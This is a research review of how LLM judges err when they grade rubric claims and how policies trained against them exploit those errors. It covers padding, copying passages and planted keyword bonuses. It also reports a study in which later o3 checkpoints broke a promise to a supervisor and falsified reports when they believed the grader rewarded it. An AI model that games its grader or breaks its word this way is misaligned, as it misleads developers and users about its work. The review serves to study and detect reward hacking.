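Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measured whether models correctly report which information their answers depended on. They asked a question together with a piece of information, such as the user's suggested answer, and told the model to end by naming any such information. They then asked the same question four times without the information. The information counted as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it but at most once in the four repeats. It counted as non-influential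 if the model gave that answer in at least three of the repeats, or hadn't given it when the information was included.

Current models did poorly. Nine of the eleven leading commercial models credited the user's suggestion in only 1% to 31% of the cases where it had been influential. GPT-5 mini credited it in 71% of those cases, but also in 65% of the cases where it had made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues improved four open models by fine-tuning them on their own responses, with only the final statement about sources corrected. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy on user suggestions rose from 0.49 to 0.86. Across six kinds of information, the trained model still made 339 errors in 2,121 responses. It left out an influential source 197 times and credited a non-influential one 142 times. In 139 of those 142 false attributions, the answer agreed with the information credited. For example, when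 asked how many houses are in a game of Monopoly, the model gave the user's suggested answer, 32, and said it would not have done so without the suggestion, but it had also answered 32 in all four repeats without the suggestion.

These are the trained model's errors, but a judge that reads only the prompt and the response would be in a similar position, because it too can see whether the answer agrees with the suggestion but can't see the repeats. Zhou and colleagues tested a simple rule that credits the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it, which amounts to matching content. With wrong suggestions, the rule had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 to 0.99, since a model seldom arrives at the same wrong answer independently. With correct suggestions, it scored only 0.53 to 0.58 for the two Qwen models, little better than chance. Most required claims are true, so a judge checking for them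 would usually face the harder case.

The study also provides a little direct evidence that a judge can miss a wrong source. Gemini 3.8 Flash decided whether each statement credited the information, and two people checked 87 of its verdicts. One of them disagreed with five. In three of those five, the judge had accepted a statement that referred to the right information but named the wrong source, for instance by crediting the user with an answer that came from the developer's instructions. Zhou and colleagues therefore required the statement to name the right source for prompts with two competing sources.

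### Misattribution as something a reward can pay for

Most of this evidence concerns judges used for evaluation. The AttributionBench, RAGTIME and checklist studies had judges mark finished texts. SEVA was trained with reinforcement learning, but Yuan and colleagues didn't use its verdicts to train another model. None of these studies measured how often a policy earned reward for a misattributed claim.

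The closest evidence is a side experiment in which Zhou and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning. Their main method, supervised fine-tuning, used no reward. In the side experiment, a response received a reward of 1 if its statement about the user's suggestion matched the suggestion's measured influence, and 0 otherwise. A response that credits a suggestion the model merely agreed with is meant to receive 0, but it could receive 1 by accident in two ways.

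One problem is that it measured influence from a single repeat without the suggestion. If a model gives the suggested answer three times in four without the suggestion, the stricter test with four repeats would usually count the suggestion as non-influential. But a single repeat gives a different answer a quarter of the time, and the model is then rewarded for crediting the suggestion. On average, the model would still get three times as much reward for reporting no reliance, so this adds noise without making it better to credit the suggestion falsely.

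A keyword rule, rather than a learned judge, checked the statements for attributions. It found only 67% to 89% of the attributions that the language-model judge recognised. If it missed a false attribution, it counted the response as making no attribution, so the response earned the reward.

After training, the policy credited almost no suggestions, including only 2% of the influential ones, and its balanced accuracy was 0.51. Suggestions were non-influential in about 79% of the training responses, so a policy that always reported no reliance would get most of the available reward. Zhou and colleagues adapted a published method but left out parts of it, including balancing influential and non-influential examples, and they draw no conclusion about that method.

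A learned judge that checks only content would give the same reward whether a claim is credited to Lind or to Cook, and whether the cited document supports the claim or is irrelevant. If a policy already tended to attach whatever source was available, that reward would not discourage it.

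## What happens when a model is trained against an imperfect judge?

During training, how strongly a false positive affects what the policy writes next depends on the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), turns each reward r into an advantage:

A = (r − m) / s

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, and the effect is stronger the further the advantage is from zero.

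Under the earlier scurvy rubric, wrongly crediting a response with the missing lemon-juice date raised its reward from 0.7 to 1.0. Suppose the policy writes four responses that each deserve 0.7 because they lack the date, and the judge makes that mistake only on the fourth, which mentions the navy's lemon juice.

| Response | Deserved reward | Judge's reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, second and third | 0.7 | 0.7 | −0.58 each |
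| Fourth | 0.7 | 1.0 | +1.73 |

If the judge's verdicts were correct, the four rewards would be equal and the policy would not change, so the judge's mistake causes the whole update. Dividing by the standard deviation also means a small error in the reward can change the policy as much as a large one. For example, the advantages would be the same if the criterion had so little weight that the false positive raised the reward only to 0.71.

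The lasting effect depends on whether the mistake follows a pattern. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, distinguishes random errors, whose chance of occurring depends only on whether the response deserves credit, from systematic errors, which depend on some other property of the response, such as its format or a keyword. If the judge's errors are random, the response wrongly given credit in the next group is no more likely to mention lemon juice than any other undeserving response, so the pushes mostly cancel over many groups.

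Random errors do weaken the training signal. If the judge credits a share ρ⁺ of the responses that don't meet a criterion and rejects a share ρ⁻ of those that do, the average verdict is 1 − ρ⁻ for a deserving response and ρ⁺ for an undeserving one. The difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With ρ⁺ at 20% and ρ⁻ at 10%, deserving responses still score higher on average, by 70% of the margin a perfect judge would give them. But if the judge credits every mention of lemon juice, its errors all reward the same behavior, and the policy learns to mention lemon juice without learning the date.

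A systematic false negative usually does less damage than a systematic false positive, which lets the policy earn the reward without stating the claim at all. If the judge rejects a paraphrase because it lacks the word "citrus", the policy can still earn the reward by stating the claim in different words.

### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by training two small models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, on sums with long decimals. A program could check every answer exactly, so they could add errors they chose to its verdicts and track the true accuracy throughout.

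| Error added to the verdicts | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Accepts wrong answers that are close to the right one | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to almost zero |

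Training was only delayed even when the program rejected every answer in English, an extreme form of false negative. One model learned to do its calculations in Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify its answers.

When the judge accepted near-misses, the false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every response then earned the full reward, so there was almost no difference in reward to learn from, and the models stopped learning to add correctly. The two keywords had different effects because a model can write "Certainly!" and still do the sum properly, whereas "python" led models to write code they couldn't run and make up its output instead of doing the arithmetic.

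The judge's error rate at the start of training didn't predict how good the model would be at the end. In one test, Egashira and colleagues halved the range of near-misses the judge accepted, so that it lay only above or only below the right answer. The judge gave fewer false positives at first, but the model ended up worse, apparently because it learned to overestimate or underestimate.

These results come from sums with planted errors and may not hold for required claims. By analogy, a judge that credits any response on the right topic would probably cause a plateau, because a policy can praise the importance of Lind's trial and still give its result. A judge that credits claims hedged with "some writers say" could do more harm if the policy learned to hedge claims it would otherwise have stated plainly.

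### Which mistake does a policy exploit first?

A judge can have many weaknesses, and training doesn't reinforce them all equally. The policy has to produce the relevant kind of text before the judge can reward it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, therefore multiply two rates, which gives what they call exposure:

exposure = how often the policy writes the pattern × how often the judge wrongly accepts it

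Suppose 10% of a policy's responses are topic-only answers, and the judge credits 20% of those. Another 2% only report the claim ("some writers say"), and the judge credits 80% of those. Per 100 responses, the policy gets 2 undeserved credits from topic-only answers and 1.6 from reports. The judge is much worse on reports, but the policy would probably exploit the topic-only weakness first.

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on mathematics problems, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and seven judges. The patterns were worthless answers, such as a response that only claims to be correct. In 12 of the 36 main runs, the policy learned to exploit one of these patterns. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false positive rate in only 6.

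A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. Of two related judges, policies exploited the more accurate one (0.979 against 0.933) in all three runs and the other in one of three. The more accurate judge accepted more of the worthless answers, which hardly ever appeared among the responses used to measure accuracy.

All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. An accepted response has an advantage of about 1.9 when the judge accepts a fifth of the responses in a group of eight, but about 0.7 when it accepts nearly two thirds. For required claims, this suggests that false positives matter most on criteria the policy seldom meets, such as stating an obscure date, because few correct responses are accepted alongside the wrongly accepted one.

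Exposure predicts only the first pattern. In several runs, another pattern later replaced it because the judge accepted the new one more often. In the scurvy example, the policy might switch from topic-only answers to "some writers say" sentences, if it still wrote such sentences occasionally.

Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy to give the worthless answers before training began, because only 19 of its 174,760 natural responses contained one. A judge of required claims makes mistakes on much more ordinary text, such as responses that state half of a claim or discuss the right subject without making the point. Any policy will often write such responses, so the judge has many chances to make these mistakes from the first step of training.

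### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied this kind of training with real rubrics and errors that had not been planted deliberately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt. In each field, one run used GPT-4o mini as the training judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, which is more accurate and costs much more to run. All other training settings were the same.

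Before training, Mahmoud and colleagues compared each candidate judge's verdicts with the majority verdicts of a reference panel on responses to 1,000 prompts per field. The panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Judge | Medicine: agreement | False positives | False negatives | Science: agreement | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
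| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

The error figures are shares of all verdicts, which makes the judges' "met" verdicts look more reliable than they were. The panel gave the untrained policy about a quarter of the available medical reward. If the policy met a quarter of the criteria, about 36% of GPT-4o mini's "met" verdicts and about 18% of GPT-OSS-120B's were wrong.

These figures depend on the panel being right. Mahmoud and colleagues checked it against about 3,200 expert labels in each field, on responses from older models to different prompts. The panel's members had macro-F1 scores between 79.4 and 81.3 out of 100. GPT-OSS-120B scored about the same, with 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, while GPT-4o mini scored 76.3 and 74.5. The panel is therefore a reasonable check on the weak judge, but there is less reason to assume it is right when it disagrees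 with GPT-OSS-120B. The two training judges were only about four to six points apart on the expert labels, a small difference compared with its effect on training.

### How much of the new credit was undeserved?

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the policy's responses at checkpoints 25 training steps apart. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met at one checkpoint but didn't at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

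exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

Suppose the judge newly credits criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects the one with weight 3. The exploitation rate is then 3/10, or 30%. If one panel member accepted that criterion, the rate would be zero. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds, which is reasonable if the panel's unanimous rejections are correct. Some new credit also comes from chance rather than learning, because the policy words its response differently each time and may happen to include a point at one checkpoint.

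| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of medical training with the weak judge, about two thirds of the new credit was for things that, according to the whole panel, the response hadn't done. Using a more capable policy didn't make up for the weak judge. For versions of the model with 14 and 32 billion parameters, this share also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 points, even though the panel rated their answers higher.

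The policy learned something useful from GPT-4o mini at first. The table gives the medical policy's reward from the panel and its scores on a fixed sample of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, which GPT-4.1 graded against physicians' rubrics.

| Training step | Panel's reward, weak judge | HealthBench, weak judge | HealthBench, strong judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
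| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The reward assigned by GPT-4o mini kept rising to the end, while the panel's reward levelled off and the HealthBench score declined after step 200. Mahmoud and colleagues put the decline at a quarter of the earlier gain, but their published scores give about a fifth. The decline is modest, and some of it could be chance because each setting was run only once. The gap between the two policies at step 450 is larger than this decline and had been growing since step 50.

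Random errors probably did not cause this pattern. Assuming the untrained policy met a quarter of the medical criteria, GPT-4o mini's J was about 0.59, so random errors at that level would have slowed the policy's improvement without making it worse later. The run with GPT-OSS-120B also shows that the policy could have kept improving. Most likely, GPT-4o mini's errors were systematic and the policy learned to write text that exploited them.

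*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same problem in later experiments, which trained models on medical and science rubrics and graded their answers with both the training judge and a stronger one. The models learned to satisfy the training judge without writing better responses. None of these comparisons shows whether meeting the rubric makes an answer better overall, which depends on what the rubric asks for.

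### Six kinds of undeserved credit

Mahmoud and colleagues collected all 53,447 cases in the four runs where the training judge gave new credit and the whole panel refused it. For each case, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence on why the training judge was wrong, leaving out the subject matter. The researchers grouped these sentences into six types, and a smaller model assigned each case to a type.

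The examples below are invented, for a user who asks how to treat a minor burn.

| Type | Share of cases | Criterion | Response that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conjunct | 32.9% | Advises cooling the burn and removing any rings nearby | "Hold the burn under cool running water." |
| Incomplete enumeration | About 3% | Lists three signs that a burn needs a doctor | "See a doctor if the burn is large or on the face." |
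| Inferred content | 17.9% | States that ice can damage burned skin | "Use cool water, not ice." |
| Missing supporting element | 16.6% | Advises leaving blisters intact because broken ones can become infected | "Leave any blisters alone." |
| Concept substitution | About 8% | Recommends a non-stick dressing | "Put an ordinary bandage on the burn." |
| Topical alignment | 21.1% | States that the burn needs 20 minutes of cooling | "Cooling is an important part of first aid for burns." |

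Only the bandage is poor advice. The other responses are sensible but incomplete, and a reader skimming them might not notice that anything was missing. The policy earned most of its undeserved reward with text like this, which a search for nonsense or obvious trickery would not find.

The judge's most common error was to credit a response that met only one of two joint requirements, even though its instructions were to return "true" only if the response met every part of the criterion. Judging the whole rubric in one call probably wasn't the main cause, because judging each criterion separately changed agreement by less than 1.5 points on the expert-labelled medical cases.

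GPT-4o mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was almost the same for both judges. The mix also barely changed between medicine and science or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that the types reflect general limits of judging by rubric rather than the weaknesses of one model. The stable mix also suggests that the policies produced more of the incomplete answers the judges already accepted, rather than finding new ways to exploit them.

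Part of that stability could come from the method. The same model described every mistake, one set of six types had to fit them all, and Mahmoud and colleagues report no human check of the labels. The descriptions also draw on the judges' explanations, which may not give the real reasons for their verdicts.

None of the six types specifically covers misattribution. If the judge credited the response that attributes Lind's trial to James Cook, the case might count as concept substitution, because the response swaps one naval figure for another, or as a missing conjunct, because it includes the finding but not the right name. A claim that the response reports without asserting could also fall under several types. The 53,447 cases therefore can't be used to tell how often the policy earned reward by naming the wrong person or by writing "some people say".

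### A warning sign in the policy's own probabilities

Measuring the exploitation rate requires three expensive models to mark every criterion at every checkpoint. Mahmoud and colleagues also devised a measure that uses no judge, the self-internalization gap, which compares how the policy writes when given the rubric with how it writes without it.

At each checkpoint, they give the policy a prompt together with its rubric, and the policy writes ten responses. They then calculate how probable those same responses are under the policy with and without the rubric in its instructions. If ℓ is the average log-probability per token of a response, the gap is

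Δ = average of (ℓ without the rubric − ℓ with the rubric)

The gap, Δ, is normally negative, because the policy is less likely to write a rubric-guided answer without the rubric. Suppose the typical token in these answers has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it. Then Δ is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, Δ rises to about −0.11. A gap closer to zero means that the policy has become more likely to write, without the rubric, the answer it would give with it.

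This only works if the rubric-guided answers are good, and they were. The panel gave the untrained medical policy 0.75 when the policy had the rubric and 0.25 when it didn't. With the rubric, the policy's score stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training with the weak judge. The policy already had most of the ability it needed, but it had to learn which points to include without being told.

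In all four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97). With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. GPT-4o mini's reward showed no sign of this. Two curves that both rise and then flatten can easily have a high correlation, so the similar timing is better evidence than the correlations.

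The practical gain was small in these runs. Among the three sizes of medical policy, stopping where the gap peaked lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's reward on a 100-point scale, while stopping where the training judge's reward peaked lost between 0.45 and 1.81. A developer can use the gap to detect that the policy has stopped improving, but not to identify which criteria the judge is getting wrong.

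### Biases planted in the reward

With a real judge, several weaknesses act at once, and it is hard to say which one the policy exploited or when it began. To separate them, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a setup called CHERRL that adds one known bias to the reward. One judge scores the response against the rubric, and a second checks for a feature unrelated to the rubric and returns 1 if it finds it and 0 otherwise:

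reward = rubric score + 0.5 × feature found

The researchers trained the policy, Qwen3-4B, on the total reward and tracked its two parts separately. They used four features: particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the response's own quality, and a fixed three-part format. They tested each feature on general instructions and on medical questions, for eight runs.

In six of them, the policy came to exploit the bias. Wang and colleagues put the start of exploitation at the first step where the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature was common among top-scoring responses. They tried 12 definitions of "clearly" and "common" and used the step that came up most often.

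| Task | Rewarded feature | Onset (training step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Warm closing phrase | 68 | 1.02 |
| Medical questions | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Medical questions | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| General instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 |
| General instructions | Three-part format | 301 | 0.86 |
| General instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

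The odds ratio shows whether high-scoring responses were more or less likely than others to have the feature during the first 60 training steps. It is the odds of finding the feature in a response with a rubric score above 0.5, divided by the odds of finding it in the other responses. If 20 of 100 high-scoring responses praised themselves (odds of 20 to 80) and 32 of 100 others did (odds of 32 to 68), the ratio would be 0.53. A ratio near 1 means the feature was about as common in both groups.

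Within each task, the policy exploited features with higher odds ratios sooner. Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the rubric also reinforces these features because they often appear in responses that deserve a high score anyway. Six runs are too few to establish this firmly, but the explanation fits what Egashira and colleagues found with sums: even rare phrases spread if they tended to occur in correct answers. If the same holds for required claims, a judge's most dangerous false positives are for text that usually accompanies a good answer, such as a confident discussion of the right topic.

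The two runs without exploitation rewarded a warm closing on general instructions and the three-part format on medical questions. Wang and colleagues suspect the policy rarely wrote either on its own, which would match the findings on exposure.

Onset came earlier with a larger bonus. For particular words on medical questions, it came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. The size of the bonus had almost no effect on how fast the three-part format spread once the policy had started to use it. Going from 20% to 30% of responses took about 140 steps each time. The format was probably hard for the model, which produced it in only 66% of attempts when asked directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

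The planted biases also made the trained models worse at the task itself. The table shows HealthBench scores for the models trained on medical questions and, for the others, scores on IFBench, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions.

| Training | HealthBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 31.7 |
| Rubric score only | 47.4 | 33.3 |
| With a bonus for particular words | 44.4 | 27.3 |
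| With a bonus for a warm closing | 43.2 | Not exploited |
| With a bonus for the three-part format | Not exploited | 27.3 |
| With a bonus for self-praise | 36.1 | 23.7 |

Some of these policies ended up worse than the model they were trained from. The self-praise bonus, which the policies took longest to exploit, did the most damage on both tests. A developer who checked only Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, would have missed this damage, because the policy trained with that bonus on general instructions scored 10.5, slightly above the original model's 10.3. Wang and colleagues think the comparing model may favor the same habits that the bonus rewarded.

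CHERRL's bonus is unusually large, at half the total rubric score, and the policy can earn it on every prompt. A false positive on one required claim is normally worth less and depends on the question. CHERRL is therefore better evidence about which features a policy picks up first than about how much harm training against an ordinary judge would do.

### Learning what the grader wants

All of these results can occur without the policy representing the judge at all. But a capable model could also learn to predict what its judge rewards and aim for that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in OpenAI's o3, using four checkpoints from a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

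A model that tries to please its grader behaves like one that tries to do what its developers want, as long as the grader and developers want the same thing. To distinguish the two, Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents in which the grader prefers one thing and users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. Any difference in behavior between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

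In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but its programming task then turns out to be impossible to finish without that tool.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when they said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The model's beliefs about the grader made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 points late. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, gave a similar result. The trend also appeared in morally unimportant choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. On average across 14 programming tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, leadership or the law, while their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less.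 The increase was clear on some tests but doubtful on others.

This result comes from one training run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. The grader in the documents was an automatic grader of code, not a judge of required claims. Still, a policy that had learned this habit could exploit a judge's weakness without first finding it by chance. If it learned that its judge credits reported claims, it could fill its answers with them.

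## Can correct verdicts on every claim still make a bad reward?

Even if the judge never makes a mistake, the reward depends only on the criteria in the rubric. A response could meet all three criteria of the earlier scurvy rubric and also falsely state that scurvy spreads from one sailor to another. It would score 10 out of 10, the same as a response without the false sentence.

Training can encourage such additions. The policy isn't given the rubric, so each extra sentence is another chance to state a claim that earns credit. Suppose a sentence has a 10% chance of stating a required claim worth 3 points and a 30% chance of being false. Adding it gains 0.3 points on average, and no points are deducted if it is false. If the rubric deducted 2 points for a false statement, the average deduction would be 0.6 points, more than the gain, and the policy would score higher on average by leaving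 the sentence out. GRPO also gives every token in a response the same advantage, so when a response scores higher than others because it states more required claims, training makes its false sentences more likely too.

*Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) makes a similar argument about systems rewarded for matching a reference answer. A response gets most of the reward for containing the expected words and loses almost none of it for adding invented details.

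### The same judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this problem in the medical policy they had trained with their stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. They had the three models of the reference panel compare its answers to 500 prompts with the untrained model's. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when not given it. Excluding ties, 432 prompts had a majority winner both with and without the rubric. On 304 of these, the panel chose the trained policy with the rubric and the untrained model without it.

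In the comparison without the rubric, the judges saw each pair in both orders and rated both answers from 1 to 7.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

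The overall rating fell less with a better training judge. In medicine it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o mini as the judge and by 0.95 with GPT-OSS-120B; in science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31, respectively. (These figures appear to come from GPT-5.4 alone, which would explain why the medical figure differs slightly from the table.) Even in the best of the four runs, science with GPT-OSS-120B, the trained policy won only 37.6% of the overall comparisons.

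To find out why, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. The table shows the share of available credit the policy earned on each kind before and after training.

| What the criterion checks | Share of weight | Credit before | Credit after |
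|---|---|---|---|
| States a specific claim | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items, such as symptoms | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Uses a suitable style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Leaves out something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Makes no factual errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

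Required claims make up about half the weight, yet the policy improved much less on them than on disclaimers and topic mentions. This makes sense because a model can advise the reader to see a doctor or mention treatment options without knowing much about the disease. But to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, it has to know the fact and guess that the rubric includes it.

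The answers also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. For the same prompt, checkpoints that earned more presence credit tended to give longer answers (a correlation of 0.53) with more claims (0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). Credit on the absence criteria was almost unrelated to length. Mahmoud and colleagues made these comparisons within each prompt because hard prompts produce both less credit and more errors, so pooling all the prompts makes credit and errors look unrelated or even opposed.

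They call this evidence correlational. Training lengthened the answers and raised presence credit over the same period, which alone could produce these correlations. A direct test would change the rubric weights or add negative criteria and then train again, which they leave to later work. But the explanation is plausible, since a reward that credits inclusion and rarely penalizes errors encourages a policy to write more.

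### Do the judges simply dislike long answers?

The judges without a rubric may have been partly punishing length. They were instructed to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter answer with none. The relevance scale also takes off marks for padding.

The scale for factual correctness also counts errors. An answer with one or two false claims scores 5, one with three or four scores 3, and one with five or more scores 1. An answer nearly three times as long, with the same proportion of false claims, would therefore score lower. The proportion may have stayed about the same, because presence credit had no relation to the share of claims that were wrong (−0.01). The ratings suggest that a patient who reads the whole answer will meet more false statements, which seems a fair reason to mark it down, but they don't show that the trained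 policy is wrong more often per claim.

Without instructions about length, model judges usually prefer longer answers. Lagonsin (2026), in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*, reports guidance from Google that lists this preference among their known biases. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 pairs of responses with a known human preference. In many pairs, the worse response is better formatted, more confident in tone or at least one and a half times as long as the other. Judges and reward models without a rubric picked the better response only about 40% to 50% of the time, no better than chance. The researchers chose difficult pairs, so these scores exaggerate how often the bias matters in ordinary use. Still, a built-in dislike of length is unlikely to explain the medical result. The instructions to value conciseness, together with real faults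 in the answers, are a likelier explanation.

Judges without a rubric aren't a reliable standard either. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) describes an experiment at Meta AI in which judges compared sections of published papers with replacements written by a model. Without a rubric, the judges preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. With a standard grading rubric, a judge scored the model's version higher every time. If the published sections were better, as the researchers assume, judges were wrong in most comparisons without a rubric and in all of them with one. For the medical answers, Mahmoud and colleagues don't report a comparison by physicians or one between answers of equal length, either of which would help settle the matter.

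Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the analysis on HealthBench, whose criteria physicians wrote. The trained policy's answers grew by a factor of 1.7, and its overall rating from judges without the rubric fell by only 0.24, with factual correctness down 0.42 and completeness up 0.84. The researchers connect the smaller effects with HealthBench's better balance, since 22.5% of its weight is on absence. That balance could explain why judges with and without the rubric disagreed less often, but not why the ratings fell less, because the policy had not trained on HealthBench's criteria and the judges giving those ratings didn't see them. The smaller fall must come from the different questions or the smaller growth in length.

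The HealthBench result also qualifies the earlier finding that this policy's HealthBench score rose during training. Three quarters of the benchmark's weight also goes to rewarding the presence of required content, and judges without a rubric rated the policy's later answers slightly worse on the same kind of conversation.

### Copying a passage instead of answering

A developer might try to fix this by rewarding the policy when its sources support what it writes. Many systems already have a model answer from retrieved documents. A common measure for such systems is faithfulness, which *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) defines as the fraction of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. This measure penalises invented claims, but a policy can score well on it without answering the question.

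Nagori (2026), in *Scrutinizing the Scrutinizer*, trained models of this kind on easily computed word-overlap measures as proxies for what such judges assess. The policies learned to copy the retrieved text. On PubMedQA, a biomedical research question set, accuracy averaged 0.21 for the trained policies, compared with 0.51 for the untrained models, counting only answers that the model stated itself. Across twelve retrained policies, those that copied more were less accurate (a correlation of −0.74). Nagori notes that a judge with no reference answer would still rate the copied text as highly faithful.

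The policies were trained on the word-overlap measures, not on a judge's verdicts, so the study shows that the copied text would pass such a judge, but not that the judge's own reward produced it. However, one widely used judge returned no score for 28% to 41% of answers from the heaviest copiers, compared with 4% to 7% of the untrained models' answers. A developer who looked only at the judge's average score would miss this. Penalizing bad formatting, a common precaution, also backfired. The copy rate was 0.99 with the penalty, compared with 0.27 in runs that only cleaned the text.

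Copying reduced accuracy only when the pasted passage replaced the answer. When a policy gave its answer first and then pasted the passage, the response was cluttered but the answer remained intact.

A policy can copy a passage instead of answering the question. Suppose the question is whether Lind's trial showed that citrus fruit works against scurvy. The policy could paste a sentence from a history book saying that Lind divided twelve sailors into pairs. The book fully supports that sentence, but the sentence doesn't answer the question. To write "Yes, it did", the policy would have to find the relevant result and draw a conclusion that could be wrong. If the pasted text included the finding, a judge of required claims would probably mark the claim "met", even though it is doubtful whether a pasted passage counts as the response's own assertion.

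Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, express the incentive in a short formula. Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that the model copied, s_c the share of copied sentences that the sources support, and s_a the share of its own sentences that they support. If the reward R is the share of all sentences with support, then

R = s_a + ρ (s_c − s_a)

In one collection with human labels, annotators found that 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of sentences the models wrote themselves were unsupported. At those rates, an answer with no copying scores 0.878 on average, and a fully copied one scores 0.981. The policy can therefore gain about 0.1 by copying, without making its own sentences more reliable.

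Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B on this reward. In the table, "expected answers" is how often the response contains the short answers the question calls for, so it roughly measures how often the response expresses the required claims.

| Training | Reward | Copied text | Words per answer | Refusals | Expected answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 6.1% | 45.5% |
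| Reward for support | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| The same, with a stronger pull towards the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| The same, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Mahmoud and colleagues' policy learned to write more, while this one learned to write less, because their rewards differ. A reward based on a list of required claims increases with each one included, so another sentence can only help. When the reward is the share of sentences that are supported, any added sentence could lower it, so the safest answer is very short. The copying penalty also made things worse by leading the model to decline most questions and fill many of its remaining answers with sentences like "The song was released", which need no evidence beyond the question.

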